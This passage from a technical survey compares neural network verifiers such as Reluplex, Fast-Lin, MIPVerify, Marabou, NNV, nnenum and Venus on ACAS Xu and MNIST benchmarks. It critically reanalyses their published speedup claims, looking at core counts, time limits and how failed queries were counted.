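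Reluplex only answers yes-or-no queries, so finding $r_0$ takes several of them. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) started with an attack, a program that looks for a nearby misclassified image but can't prove that the one it finds is the nearest. They then used Reluplex to check whether a misclassified image exists within half that distance, and kept halving the remaining interval until it was shorter than 0.001. Starting from 0.08, that takes up to seven queries. The last few are likely to be the hardest, because they test distances close to $r_0$.

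### How Fast-Lin computes a lower bound

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, avoided the search over ReLU phases. Fast-Lin encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines, the same pair that Neurify uses. Passing these lines through the network gives a linear lower bound $a \cdot x + k$ on the margin $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$. Its smallest value over all images within $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ is

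$$a \cdot x_0 + k - \epsilon \|a\|_1,$$

where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If this number is positive, no image in the region gets label $j$. The lines depend on each unit's range, which widens as $\epsilon$ grows, so Fast-Lin recomputes $a$ and $k$ for each $\epsilon$ it tries. It runs a binary search of at most 15 steps and reports the largest $\epsilon$ it can prove safe.

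Suppose the margin is 1 + max(0, x) − max(0, 2x) and the starting input is x = 0. For positive x the margin is 1 − x, so the label changes at x = 1 and the minimum distortion is 1. For x between −ε and ε, Fast-Lin uses the bounds that the first ReLU is at least x/2 and the second is at most x + ε. The margin is therefore at least 1 − x/2 − ε, and the lowest value of this bound is 1 − 1.5ε, at x = ε. This is positive only for ε below 2/3, so Fast-Lin reports about 0.67. A change of 0.8 is also safe, but Fast-Lin can't prove it, even with more running time.

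### What the factor of 10,000 compares

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with Reluplex on two toy MNIST classifiers, one with two layers of 20 units and one with three. These networks have at most 60 ReLUs, a fifth as many as an ACAS Xu network. The target label was the runner-up (the label with the second-highest score), a random label or the least likely one. All figures are averages over 100 images, and the ratios in the table are calculated from the published times.

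| Layers | Target label | Fast-Lin bound | Exact distortion | Fast-Lin time | Reluplex time | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0415 | 3.09 ms | 134 s | 43,000 |
| 2 | Random | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 3.25 ms | 38 s | 12,000 |
| 2 | Least likely | 0.0448 | 0.1171 | 3.37 ms | 360 s | 107,000 |
| 3 | Runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0423 | 5.58 ms | 4.7 hours | 3.0 million |
| 3 | Random | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 6.12 ms | 11.6 hours | 6.8 million |
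| 3 | Least likely | 0.0304 | 0.1045 | 6.62 ms | 12.6 hours | 6.9 million |

The published claim is modest, since every ratio in this table is above 10,000. The set-up was also fair to Reluplex, because Weng and colleagues measured every method on a single processor core and switched off the automatic parallelism in their own code. Fast-Lin is written in Python, so a faster language might have widened the gap.

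Fast-Lin's speedup over Reluplex depends on the size of the network, though, so no single figure describes it. With random targets, going from two layers to three made Reluplex about 1,100 times slower but Fast-Lin less than twice as slow. The speedup is mostly due to how quickly Reluplex's search grows, and it would have been higher still on a slightly larger network if Reluplex had been run to completion.

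Fast-Lin's bounds are also lower than the exact values. For random targets on the two-layer network, Fast-Lin proves changes safe up to an average of 0.0309, while the true limit averages 0.0777. On a display with 256 grey levels, these are about 8 and 20 levels. Across the six rows, the exact value is 2.2 to 3.4 times Fast-Lin's bound, slightly more than the two to three times given in the abstract.

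The speedup is meaningful only for questions that Fast-Lin can answer. For an image with exactly the average values for random targets on the two-layer network, both programs prove that a change of 0.02 is safe, and Fast-Lin does so 12,000 times faster. At 0.05, Reluplex still proves safety, but Fast-Lin returns no answer. At 0.1, Reluplex produces a misclassified image, which Fast-Lin never does.

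A fast attack can add an upper bound to Fast-Lin's lower bound on the smallest change that causes a misclassification. For random targets, the attack that Weng and colleagues used found misclassified images at an average distance of 0.0806 on the two-layer network and 0.0811 on the three-layer one, only 4% and 19% above the exact values. A user could therefore run Fast-Lin and an attack together and learn that the smallest such change is between about 0.031 and 0.081. Reluplex would take longer but find the exact value.

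A better baseline for Fast-Lin is another program that computes lower bounds. Weng and colleagues tested two that use Gurobi and Planet's triangle relaxation. The more thorough one solves linear programs for every layer, and the other solves them only for the output. For random targets, the thorough version gave a bound of 0.0319 to Fast-Lin's 0.0309 on two layers, and 0.0246 to 0.0229 on three. It took 1.93 and 7.16 seconds, so Fast-Lin was about 590 and 1,170 times faster. The output-only version gave nearly the same bounds, and Fast-Lin was 72 and 48 times faster than it. These ratios are far smaller than 6.8 million, but they compare programs that compute the same quantity almost equally well.

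Linear programming improves on Fast-Lin's bounds only slightly, so Fast-Lin's shortcuts cause little of the gap to the exact answer. Most of the gap comes from relaxing the ReLUs one at a time. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar gap with linear programs that took more computation. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the distances at which an attack succeeded were 1.5 to 5 times the proved bounds.

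The gap between Fast-Lin's bound and the true minimum distortion may also widen on networks that Reluplex can't handle. With 1,024 units per layer and random targets, the attack's distance was 4.2 times Fast-Lin's bound for two layers and 6.7 times for three. Some of that difference may come from the attack missing smaller distortions, since the true minimums are unknown. Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true minimum for a network with $n$ units when distortion is measured as the sum of all pixel changes.

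### AI2 counts proofs instead of dividing times

The comparison between Reluplex and AI2, an incomplete verifier from ETH Zurich, has the same difficulty. AI2 passes a zonotope, which is a symmetric flat-sided shape, through the network so that it contains every possible set of values at each layer. Unlike a box, a zonotope can represent two units whose values rise and fall together. AI2 can also track up to 64 zonotopes, which works like a limited number of case splits.

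*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compared its own verifier with Reluplex on seven MNIST networks, ranging from three layers of 20 units to nine layers of 200. It tested 60 properties on each network, with a limit of one hour per property. Each property tested robustness to brightening, in which any pixel within $\delta$ of full brightness could become brighter. The tests used six values of $\delta$ from 0.001 to 0.085.

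On networks of up to 600 units, AI2 and Reluplex proved roughly the same properties, and Reluplex typically took a few minutes. On six layers of 200 units, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On nine layers of 200 units, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. These figures count proofs completed within a time limit, so an "unknown" from AI2 does not count as a success. The comparison therefore avoids the main problem with dividing Fast-Lin's time by Reluplex's.

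The counts leave out the counterexamples Reluplex found for some properties of the largest network, whereas AI2 can only prove properties. Gehr and colleagues attribute AI2's slightly higher number of proofs on the smaller networks to Reluplex crashing on some properties. Their plot of average running times is harder to use because it includes every outcome. A crash after ten seconds makes Reluplex look fast, and a failed proof by AI2 counts as a completed run.

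Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex without a time limit on large networks, and it often took more than 24 hours. AI2 averaged less than 10 seconds per property with a single zonotope, so the speedup on those properties could exceed a factor of 8,000. But they had picked properties that AI2 had already proved, so the sample contains none of AI2's failures.

Reluplex usually needed minutes for networks of up to 600 units in the AI2 test, but averaged 11.6 hours for networks of at most 60 units in the Fast-Lin test. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. The brightening in the AI2 test affects only pixels that are already bright (84 of the 784 in one example from the paper), so fewer ReLUs are likely to be undecided. Each AI2 property is also a single query at a fixed $\delta$, whereas a search for the minimum distortion has to settle the hard queries near the limit. A speedup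 over Reluplex on MNIST in one paper is therefore weak evidence of the speedup to expect in the other.

### MIPVerify and its borrowed baselines

MIPVerify computes the exact minimum distortion, as Reluplex does, so their running times are directly comparable. It writes the network as a MILP and uses Gurobi to minimise the distortion in one run, whereas Reluplex needs a series of yes-or-no queries. Gurobi can also use the closest misclassified image found so far to discard parts of the search that contain nothing closer.

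The first comparison with Reluplex, in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng and Tedrake, 2017), used a baseline from a personal communication with Guy Katz, who gave a median of two to three days for a network of the same size and architecture. Tjeng and Tedrake's program ran on a four-core desktop computer and searched for the smallest total pixel change in 90 cases. It took a median of 1,116 seconds and a mean of 3,081 seconds, which is 155 to 232 times faster when comparing medians, or 56 to 84 times faster when Katz's median is divided by their mean. Their slowest case took almost 11 hours, only 4 to 7 times faster than Katz's median.

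The baseline is uncertain. Carlini and colleagues report that Reluplex finished only 6 of 90 searches of this kind on their ordinary network. If Katz's figure refers to those searches, it can't be the median of all 90, because more than half of them timed out.

In a later version of the paper, Tjeng and Tedrake switched to the small networks from the Fast-Lin paper and claimed a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude. They downloaded the same trained weights, so different weights can't explain the speedup, but they copied the Reluplex times instead of measuring them, as the Columbia group did for Neurify. Computing time may have been a reason, since at the published averages the 600 Reluplex searches in the Fast-Lin test add up to about 120 days on one core.

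The paper shows the comparison in a bar chart and gives no table of times, so readers can check the claim only roughly. With random targets on the three-layer network, a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times would mean that MIPVerify took between 42 seconds and 7 minutes on average.

Tjeng and Tedrake ran MIPVerify on a virtual machine with eight virtual processors at 2.2 GHz, while the Reluplex times come from one core at 2.0 GHz. The difference in clock speed hardly matters, but if MIPVerify kept all eight processors busy, its speedup in core time would be about 12 to 125 times. MIPVerify also used Gurobi, which is faster than Reluplex's GLPK, and ran a single minimisation where Reluplex ran up to about seven queries. The MILP method therefore accounts for only part of a hundredfold speedup, but these differences don't easily explain a thousandfold one.

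If MIPVerify found the exact answer in 42 seconds, as estimated, Fast-Lin was about 7,000 times faster than MIPVerify on the same network. The remaining factor of about 1,000 in Fast-Lin's 6.8-million-fold speedup over Reluplex would come from Reluplex being slower than MIPVerify at finding the exact answer.

### Progressive tightening and the missing rivals

MIPVerify depends on good ranges for each unit, since a unit with a settled phase needs no 0-or-1 variable. Tjeng and Tedrake describe three ways to compute these ranges:

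- interval arithmetic, which is the same as bound propagation and needs only matrix operations
- a linear program that allows fractional values for the 0-or-1 variables
- a full MILP for the unit, which gives the best range but can take exponentially long (stopping it early still gives a valid bound)

Progressive tightening tries a fast method first and moves to a slower one only if the unit is still undecided. Suppose a unit's input is max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1.2, with x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −1.2 to 0.8, which includes both negative and positive values, so MIPVerify goes on to a linear program. With Planet's triangles, the linear program limits the sum of the two ReLUs to 1, so the input is at most −0.2. The unit therefore always outputs zero, and MIPVerify can drop its variable.

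Tjeng and Tedrake also tried to compare MIPVerify with other MILP verifiers. Those verifiers had no public code, so they removed features from MIPVerify that the others lacked. The most important was asymmetric bounds, which are separate lower and upper limits for each ReLU. Replacing the two limits with a single constant raised the mean time per image from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds, a factor of about 1,300.

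In the Oxford group's test of MILP encodings on ACAS Xu, the same change had made the program only somewhat worse. The networks were different, but how the ranges were computed may also explain the smaller effect. The Oxford group took its ranges from Planet's relaxation in both variants, so the single constant affected only the final search. MIPVerify uses the encoding of earlier layers to compute the ranges for later ones, so a looser encoding can loosen every later range too.

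The ablation is good evidence that asymmetric bounds matter a great deal in MIPVerify, but weak evidence about the rival programs, whose developers may have had other ways to get tight ranges or a faster search. In Lu and Kumar's test, the Oxford group's MILP program was faster than MIPVerify.

### Why the training method changes the running time

The 3.52 seconds are for a convolutional network trained to be provably robust to changes of up to 0.1. MIPVerify took 135.74 seconds per image, about 39 times as long, on a second network with the same architecture. That network was trained to correctly label images that an attack altered at each training step.

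Tjeng and Tedrake attribute the difference to the number of undecided ReLUs. A robust network's output must stay nearly constant when the image changes slightly, and they believe this makes many units stay on or stay off throughout the region. Training for provable robustness probably has a stronger effect, because it rewards a network for a good computed bound, and undecided ReLUs worsen that bound. It also narrows the gap between the bound an incomplete verifier proves and the distance at which an attack succeeds. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, that distance was less than 1.5 times the proved bound on MNIST networks trained this way.

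The advantage can be confined to the region used in training. In the provably robust network, the number of undecided ReLUs jumped once the allowed change exceeded 0.102, just above the training value of 0.1. The network trained with attacks showed no such jump. Benchmarking the same network at 0.11 instead of 0.1 could therefore give quite different running times.

Reluplex benefits from robust training too, though the reason is less clear. Carlini and colleagues ran 90 searches on an ordinary network and 90 on an adversarially trained version. Reluplex finished 38 on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one, even though the nearest misclassified images were about four times farther away on the latter, which should have made the regions larger and harder to search. Carlini and colleagues checked whether fewer ReLUs switched phase between the original image and the misclassified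 one, and found no significant difference. That check compares only two points, so it can't show how many ReLUs were undecided across the whole region.

Removing small weights also reduced timeouts. Tjeng and Tedrake set 90% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero in a robust network with 500 hidden units. The share of images on which MIPVerify timed out fell from 16.45% to 0.79%, while the test error rose from 4.18% to 4.93%.

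Two versions of the paper report this experiment with identical timeout rates but different mean times. In the earlier version, the mean fell from 127.9 seconds to 12.4 after the change, a 10-fold speedup. In the later version, it fell from 312.4 seconds to 22.2, a 14-fold speedup. The two sets of means agree closely if the earlier version left out timeouts and the later one counted each as about 1,250 seconds. That would probably mean that the program and the runs were the same, and that the speedup rose by more than a third only because unfinished images were counted differently.

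## Marabou, star sets and nnenum on ACAS Xu (2019 to 2020)

Reluplex was the main baseline for the speedups claimed in 2018. Over the next two years, developers of new verifiers also compared them with ReluVal, Neurify and Reluplex's successor, Marabou. They mostly ran these older tools themselves, and several used the same 180 queries, which test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks.

### What changed from Reluplex to Marabou

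Largely the same group that wrote Reluplex released Marabou in 2019. Marabou keeps Reluplex's basic loop of repairs and case splits. Its developers made three main changes:

- They replaced GLPK with their own simplex solver, because passing queries to GLPK and reading back the results had slowed Reluplex down.
- They added ReluVal's method of bounding each unit with linear formulas in the inputs. Reluplex had tightened bounds using one constraint at a time, without considering the structure of the network.
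- They added direct support for max-pooling and a parallel divide-and-conquer mode.

In divide-and-conquer mode, Marabou first tries to solve the whole query within a short time limit. If it runs out of time, it splits the input region into parts and tries each one with a longer limit. Different cores can work on different parts. In the developers' tests, the first limit was 5 seconds, each timeout produced four parts, and each new limit was 1.5 times the previous one.

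The cost of failed attempts grows quickly. Each round can have four times as many parts, running for 1.5 times as long, so it can take six times as much core time. If every attempt fails for $n$ rounds, the total in core-seconds is

$$5\,(1 + 6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^{n-1}) = 6^n - 1.$$

Five such rounds take 7,775 core-seconds, more than half of the 14,400 available in an hour on four cores, and a sixth round would not fit. So the mode works well only if most parts become easy after a few cuts.

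### Marabou's results depend on the number of cores

The Marabou paper evaluates the tool in this mode on four cores, with a limit of one hour per query. It compares Marabou with Reluplex, ReluVal and Planet on the 180 ACAS Xu queries, and with Planet on CollisionDetection and TwinStream. ReluVal was not run on those two suites because of technical difficulties. Marabou generally beat Planet but lost to ReluVal on most ACAS Xu queries. The paper plots individual running times and claims no average speedup.

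Marabou was slower than ReluVal with four cores, but it caught up as the number of cores increased and was faster on average with 64. With 64 cores, both programs solved every ACAS Xu query within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Marabou generally outperformed Planet and Reluplex and solved all the ACAS Xu queries within one hour on four cores. The second claim appears to combine two experiments, since Marabou's developers claimed to have solved every query with 64 cores and two hours.

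The divide-and-conquer mode's performance can be uneven. In the 2020 NNV paper, Tran and colleagues ran Marabou with and without it on property 3. The mode was faster on 26 of the 45 networks and tied on one, but it took 111,880 seconds in total, compared with 19,466 for ordinary Marabou. One network accounted for 73,560 seconds of the mode's total. The mode helped much more on property 1, where it solved all 45 networks with a five-hour limit and ordinary Marabou solved 38, according to *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*.

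### Exact reachability with star sets

A group based at Vanderbilt University took a different approach. Instead of searching for a counterexample, its method computes every output that the network can produce from a region of inputs, and then checks whether any of them violates the property. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, published in 2019, represent a set of values as a star set:

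$$\Theta = \{\,c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d\,\}.$$

Here $c$ is a centre point, the $v_i$ are fixed directions, and the linear constraints $C\alpha \le d$ limit how far a point can move in each direction. An ACAS Xu region needs only five directions, one per input.

The method pushes the set through the network one layer at a time:

1. Apply the layer's weights $W$ and biases $b$. This changes $c$ to $Wc + b$ and each $v_i$ to $Wv_i$, and leaves the constraints alone.
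2. For each ReLU, use linear programming to find the range of its input. If the range is entirely positive, keep the set as it is. If it is entirely negative, set that unit to zero.
3. If the range includes both signs, split the set in two. Keep the positive part unchanged and set the unit to zero in the negative part.
4. After the last layer, check each remaining set against the property.

For the |x| network with x between −1 and 1, the inputs to the two hidden units form the set (α, −α) with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. Splitting on the first unit and applying its ReLU gives (α, −α) for α ≥ 0 and (0, −α) for α < 0. The second ReLU changes the first set to (α, 0) and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the two units gives outputs between 0 and 1 in both cases, so the output is always below 1.5.

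In the worst case, the number of sets doubles with every ReLU, but the actual numbers are much smaller. In the NNV paper, they ranged from 88 to 70,631 per network on property 3. The method has to process all of these sets even when the outputs are far from violating the property, whereas a branch-and-bound verifier could discard the whole region after computing one loose bound.

The extra work gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. If the property is false, the method can return every input that violates it. The output sets can also be reused for another property with the same input region.

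### A 19-fold speedup with 90 times as many cores

Tran and colleagues reported that the exact star method was about 19 times faster than Reluplex on average. They tested 17 cases in which a network satisfies property 1, 3 or 4, using a cloud server. The star method used 90 cores, while Reluplex runs on one. Reluplex finished every query within its 24-hour limit.

The published average, 18.9, is the arithmetic mean of the 17 speedups. Their median is 17.5, but the ratio of total times is only 7.7, because the one query from property 1 accounts for three-quarters of the star method's total time and had a speedup of 4.

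Tran and colleagues also varied the number of cores on one network, for which Reluplex took 653 seconds. The ratios below are calculated from their times.

| Cores | Star method (s) | Speedup over Reluplex | Speedup by core time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 790 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| 90 | 31 | 21 | 0.23 |

The entire speedup on this query came from parallelism. The largest of the 17 speedups was 62, so if all 90 cores were busy, Reluplex used less core time on every query. The results still show that the star method parallelises very well up to 10 cores, which Reluplex could not do.

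Tran and colleagues also tested an incomplete version that encloses each undecided ReLU in Planet's triangle instead of splitting. On one core, it was 118 times faster than Reluplex on average and proved 16 of the 17 properties. In the same table, zonotopes, the shapes used by AI2, have an average speedup of 12,734. But the zonotope method proved only five of the 17 properties, so most of the runs behind that average ended in "unknown".

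### NNV's improved times on two properties

The group included the star method in NNV, a MATLAB tool it still develops. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV entered the 2026 verification competition. For the 2020 version, the group reduced the number of linear programs. Tran and colleagues compared this version with Reluplex, Marabou and ReluVal on one desktop computer, and reported using four cores.

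In total time over all 45 networks, the exact method was 20.7 times faster than Reluplex on property 3 and 25.3 times faster on property 4. For property 3, the median of the 45 speedups is 22, so the result doesn't depend on a few extreme queries. Using four cores can account for at most a fourfold speedup, which leaves a factor of at least five. These results are much stronger evidence for the method than the 90-core result.

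Tran and colleagues left out properties 1 and 2, citing space and long running times. The face-lattice paper, by members of the same group, gives results for both with a five-hour time limit. NNV's exact method solved 14 of the 45 networks on each property, while Reluplex solved 28 on property 1 and 43 on property 2, so the ranking was reversed on these properties.

The face-lattice paper also reports longer NNV times for the other two properties: 7,457 seconds instead of 1,371 on property 3, and 1,157 instead of 470 on property 4. The NNV paper came out a month later, so the improved algorithm may explain the difference. With the longer time, the speedup over Reluplex on property 3 would be 3.8.

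The two papers share other measurements but describe them differently. Both give 25,110 seconds for Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode on property 4. The NNV paper says all its experiments used four cores, while the face-lattice paper says this mode had eight processors. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the computer's i7-6700 processor has four physical cores and can run eight threads.

NNV's exact method, which gives complete answers as ReluVal does, took 3.3 times as long as ReluVal on property 3 and 17 times as long on property 4. Tran and colleagues instead reported that their incomplete method was 8 times faster than ReluVal on property 3. But this method left 16 of the 45 networks unsettled. On the 29 it settled, it took 27.8 seconds in total and ReluVal took 21.5. Restricting the comparison with Reluplex to the same 29 networks reduces the incomplete method's speedup from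 547 times to 191 times.

### How nnenum speeds up path enumeration

nnenum, released in 2020, uses the same exact method as NNV, and three of NNV's developers also worked on it. Each final star set corresponds to one path through the network, meaning one combination of ReLU phases. nnenum still goes through every path for a true property but spends much less time on each one.

Its developers added one change at a time and ran all 180 queries with a limit of ten minutes each. The most important changes were these:

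- **Search order.** NNV processes all the sets in one layer before moving to the next. nnenum follows one path to the end before starting another, so it can find a counterexample early. This raised the number of solved queries from about 90 to 120.
- **A known point.** nnenum keeps track of one actual point in each set. If a unit's input is positive at that point, the program only has to check whether it can also be negative, which takes one linear program instead of two.
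- **A looser enclosure.** nnenum also encloses each star set in a zonotope, whose range it can find by simple addition. If that range already settles the sign of a unit's input, no linear program is needed. Together with the known point, this raised the number of solved queries to about 145.
- **Tighter zonotopes.** After each split, nnenum shrinks the zonotope to fit the new set more closely, which lets it skip more linear programs.

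With these changes and 12 threads on a six-core laptop, nnenum solved all 180 queries, each within ten minutes. It used the free solver GLPK, while some competing tools used Gurobi, so a faster solver does not explain its lead.

### nnenum against Marabou, Neurify, NNV and ERAN

The developers ran all the tools on the same laptop. On properties 1 to 4, nnenum beat Marabou and NNV and was the only tool to solve every query within the limit. When Neurify finished, it was faster than nnenum on all but the hardest queries.

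Property 1 strongly favours Neurify. It requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below 1,500, but on one network the score never reaches 1, so a rough bound is enough for a proof, while nnenum has to work through every path. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* reports a separate test of property 1 in which Neurify solved all 45 networks and Marabou timed out on 13.

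Without property 1, nnenum was faster than Neurify on queries that took more than about two seconds. Neurify led on easier queries partly because nnenum needed about 0.6 seconds to start Python, and Neurify had solved 80 queries by then. The developers excluded property 1 after seeing the results, but they published the results with and without it and said that Neurify was the clear winner on that property.

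nnenum's developers claimed a speedup of more than 100 times over NNV. On property 9, for example, NNV took about 150 times as long, although both programs explored exactly 338,600 paths. The speedup therefore reflects the cost per path, not a smaller search. It does not separate the new algorithms from the move from MATLAB to Python, but the tests of individual changes show that the algorithms made a substantial difference.

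ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that combines bound propagation with MILP, could be tested only on property 9 because its code supported no other ACAS Xu property at the time. It split the input region into a fixed 6,300 parts, and its running time did not include the work of finding that number. nnenum was still faster than both ERAN and Neurify on this property. Its developers noted that NNV's slower implementation of the same method would have suggested the opposite ranking, so a single implementation can be a poor guide to a method's speed.

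### Venus and the cost of a failed query

Venus, from Imperial College London, combines input splitting with MILP. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) describes how Venus looks for pairs of ReLUs in which fixing the phase of one also fixes the phase of the other. Venus adds these dependencies as constraints, so that Gurobi can skip impossible combinations.

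They ran Venus, Neurify and Marabou on one four-core computer with a limit of one hour per query. The image queries tested robustness on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The last column is calculated from their times for queries that Venus and Neurify both solved and, for ACAS Xu, that Marabou solved too.

| Suite | Solved: Venus / Neurify / Marabou | Venus's speedup over Neurify, all queries | Same, jointly solved queries |
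|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (100) | 100 / 65 / 0 | 21 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 (100) | 100 / 76 / 0 | 102 | 1.4 |
| ACAS Xu (172) | 170 / 167 / 156 | 1.2 | 0.46 |

On MNIST, Neurify was about 82 times faster than Venus on the queries in the last column. Neurify ran out of memory on the other 35, and Botoeva and colleagues counted each failure as a one-hour timeout. Those failures account for 126,000 of Neurify's 126,007 seconds. The computer had 16 GB of memory, and more might have changed the result. The success rates are more informative than either speedup. Venus solved every image query, and Neurify solved about two-thirds to three-quarters.

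The programs also had different numbers of threads. On the image queries, Neurify had one thread, while Venus had two processes for splitting the input region and two for solving the parts. On ACAS Xu, Neurify had two threads, while Venus had two splitting processes and four solving processes. Botoeva and colleagues switched off dependency analysis, Venus's main new idea, for ACAS Xu, so those results don't measure its effect. On MNIST, they tested Venus's features separately. Turning on all of them cut the total time by a factor of 2.3 compared with plain MILP.

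The gap between Venus and Neurify was smaller in another group's test. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) introduced a verifier of the same name and compared it with four others on 300 robustness queries, with a 300-second limit. Marabou and Neurify each ran on one thread. PEREGRiNN proved 206 properties, nnenum 172, Venus 159, Neurify 149 and Marabou 125. Neurify proved the most when the limit was very short.

### VeriNet reports true and false properties separately

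VeriNet, also from Imperial College, builds on Neurify's way of computing bounds. When the linear-programming solver returns a spurious counterexample (an input that does not violate the property), VeriNet starts a gradient-based search for a real one from that input. It also estimates which ReLU has the greatest effect on the output bounds and splits on that one.

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, reported speedups over other complete verifiers on MNIST of about 10 times for true properties and 1,000 times for false ones. As in the Oxford group's 2017 test, a single average would have hidden this difference. The larger figure depends on the time limit, because their verifier, VeriNet, found every counterexample in less than a second, while comparable programs sometimes timed out after an hour. Each of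 those timeouts gives a recorded speedup of more than 3,600 times.

### Did comparisons improve after 2018?

The groups in the table below timed rival tools themselves. This gave better baselines than those in the Neurify and MIPVerify papers, which used Reluplex times copied from earlier papers.

| Tool and claim | Baseline times | Cores or threads | Time limit | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou: generally faster than Planet, slower than ReluVal | Measured | 4 | 1 hour | ACAS Xu 1–4; two more suites for Planet |
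| Star sets: 19 times faster than Reluplex | Measured | 90 against 1 | 24 hours for Reluplex | 17 from ACAS Xu 1, 3 and 4 |
| NNV: 21 and 25 times faster than Reluplex | Measured | 4 against 1 | None evident | ACAS Xu 3 and 4 |
| nnenum: over 100 times faster than NNV | Measured | 12 threads for nnenum | 10 minutes | ACAS Xu 1–4; others separately |
| Venus: 1.2 times faster than Neurify and 7 times faster than Marabou | Measured | 6 processes against 2 threads for Neurify | 1 hour | 172 from ACAS Xu 1–10 |

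Readers could also check more of the results, because Tran and colleagues listed a time for every network, whereas Katz and colleagues had published only totals for each ACAS Xu property. With the individual times, readers can calculate medians, apply a different time limit, or leave out the networks that an incomplete method failed to settle. Marabou's and nnenum's developers also reported clearly where an older program beat theirs.

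Parallelism remained a problem, and the 90-core comparison was less even than any in the ReluVal or Neurify papers. Tuning was also a problem. nnenum's developers chose its optimisations using the same 180 queries on which they later compared it with other tools, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Botoeva and colleagues gave Venus one group of settings for ACAS Xu and another for the two image suites, but they ran Marabou with its published settings on all three, and Marabou solved nothing on the image networks.

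## Convolutional robustness benchmarks from the Oxford group (2019 to 2020)

In 2019, the Oxford group moved from small networks such as those of ACAS Xu to convolutional networks, which classify images by applying small filters across them and can have thousands of inputs and ReLUs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the journal version of the 2017 and 2018 studies, appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2020. It kept the four earlier suites (CollisionDetection, ACAS, TwinStream and PCAMNIST) and added two based on convolutional MNIST classifiers. It also introduced BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier that splits on ReLUs instead of inputs.

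Later in 2019, Lu and Kumar released a larger suite of convolutional queries based on CIFAR-10 images. The suite became known as OVAL, and the developers of the first complete verifiers to run on graphics processors (GPUs) reported their speedups on it.

### How BaBSR chooses a ReLU

The group's earlier verifier, BaBSB, computes two fast bounds for every input it could split. Doing the same for ReLUs would take two bounds for each undecided ReLU, and a query on the smallest CIFAR-10 network typically has about 1,300 undecided ReLUs. BaBSR instead scores every ReLU in a single backward pass.

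Take a ReLU whose input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Let $b$ be its bias (the constant added to its weighted sum), and let $g$ be the amount by which the output falls, in the fast bound's approximation, when the ReLU's value rises by one. With $a = u/(u-l)$, the ReLU's own contribution to the lower bound is

$$-a\,g\,b + \frac{u\,l}{u-l}\max(g, 0).$$

The last term is negative or zero, and represents the looseness of the relaxation. A split removes it. The contribution becomes 0 in the branch where the ReLU is off and $-gb$ in the branch where it is on. BaBSR's score is the size of the smaller of the two changes:

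$$s = \left|\min\big(a\,g\,b,\; (a-1)\,g\,b\big) - \frac{u\,l}{u-l}\max(g, 0)\right|.$$

For example, suppose $l = -1$, $u = 3$, $b = 0.4$ and $g = 2$. Removing the relaxation raises the bound by 1.5. The bias term adds 0.6 in one branch and subtracts 0.2 in the other, so the score is the smaller total, 1.3. If $l$ were −0.1, the ReLU would almost always be on, and the score would be only 0.17.

BaBSR splits the ReLU with the highest score. For each part of the search, it uses a single linear program to bound the output and faster methods to get the ranges of the hidden units. This makes computing bounds faster than in BaBSB, which uses linear programs for the hidden units as well.

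BaBSR scores each ReLU on the assumption that splitting it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. That assumption fails on TwinStream, where every ReLU has an identical copy, and BaBSR was among the worst ReLU-splitting methods there.

### Two MNIST suites with preset radii

The first new suite has 1,000 properties on a network with 4,804 ReLUs, and the second has 1,200 on a reduced version with 1,226 ReLUs. Each property states that no change of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel alters the predicted label. Bunel and colleagues picked test images at random and used seven preset values of $\epsilon$ for each network, from 0.14 to 0.175 for the larger one and from 0.11 to 0.14 for the reduced one. They did not use a verifier to choose the images or the values. Each run used one core of the group's usual i7-5930K processor and had a limit of one hour.

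The group first compared other tools with MIPplanet, its own MILP program, on the properties that MIPplanet solved within 100 seconds, and dropped those that did much worse. Given the same 100 seconds, Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB solved none of these properties. BaBSB solved some, but did much worse than MIPplanet. Input splitting fails here because, with 784 inputs, BaBSB takes a long time to choose each split, and halving one pixel's range usually changes the output very little.

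Splitting on ReLUs was not enough by itself, since reluBaB does that too. For each part of the search, reluBaB recomputes the range of every hidden unit with linear programs, which could mean solving about 2,450 of them on the reduced network. The group reports 0.17 seconds per linear program on this network, so one part could take up to seven minutes.

Only BaBSR, MIPplanet and ERAN went on to the full suites. BaBSR did best overall. On the reduced network, it was much faster than MIPplanet on easy properties but slightly behind on the hardest ones. On the larger network, it led throughout, especially on false properties. BaBSR and MIPplanet used the same ranges for the hidden units, so neither search method had the advantage of better ranges.

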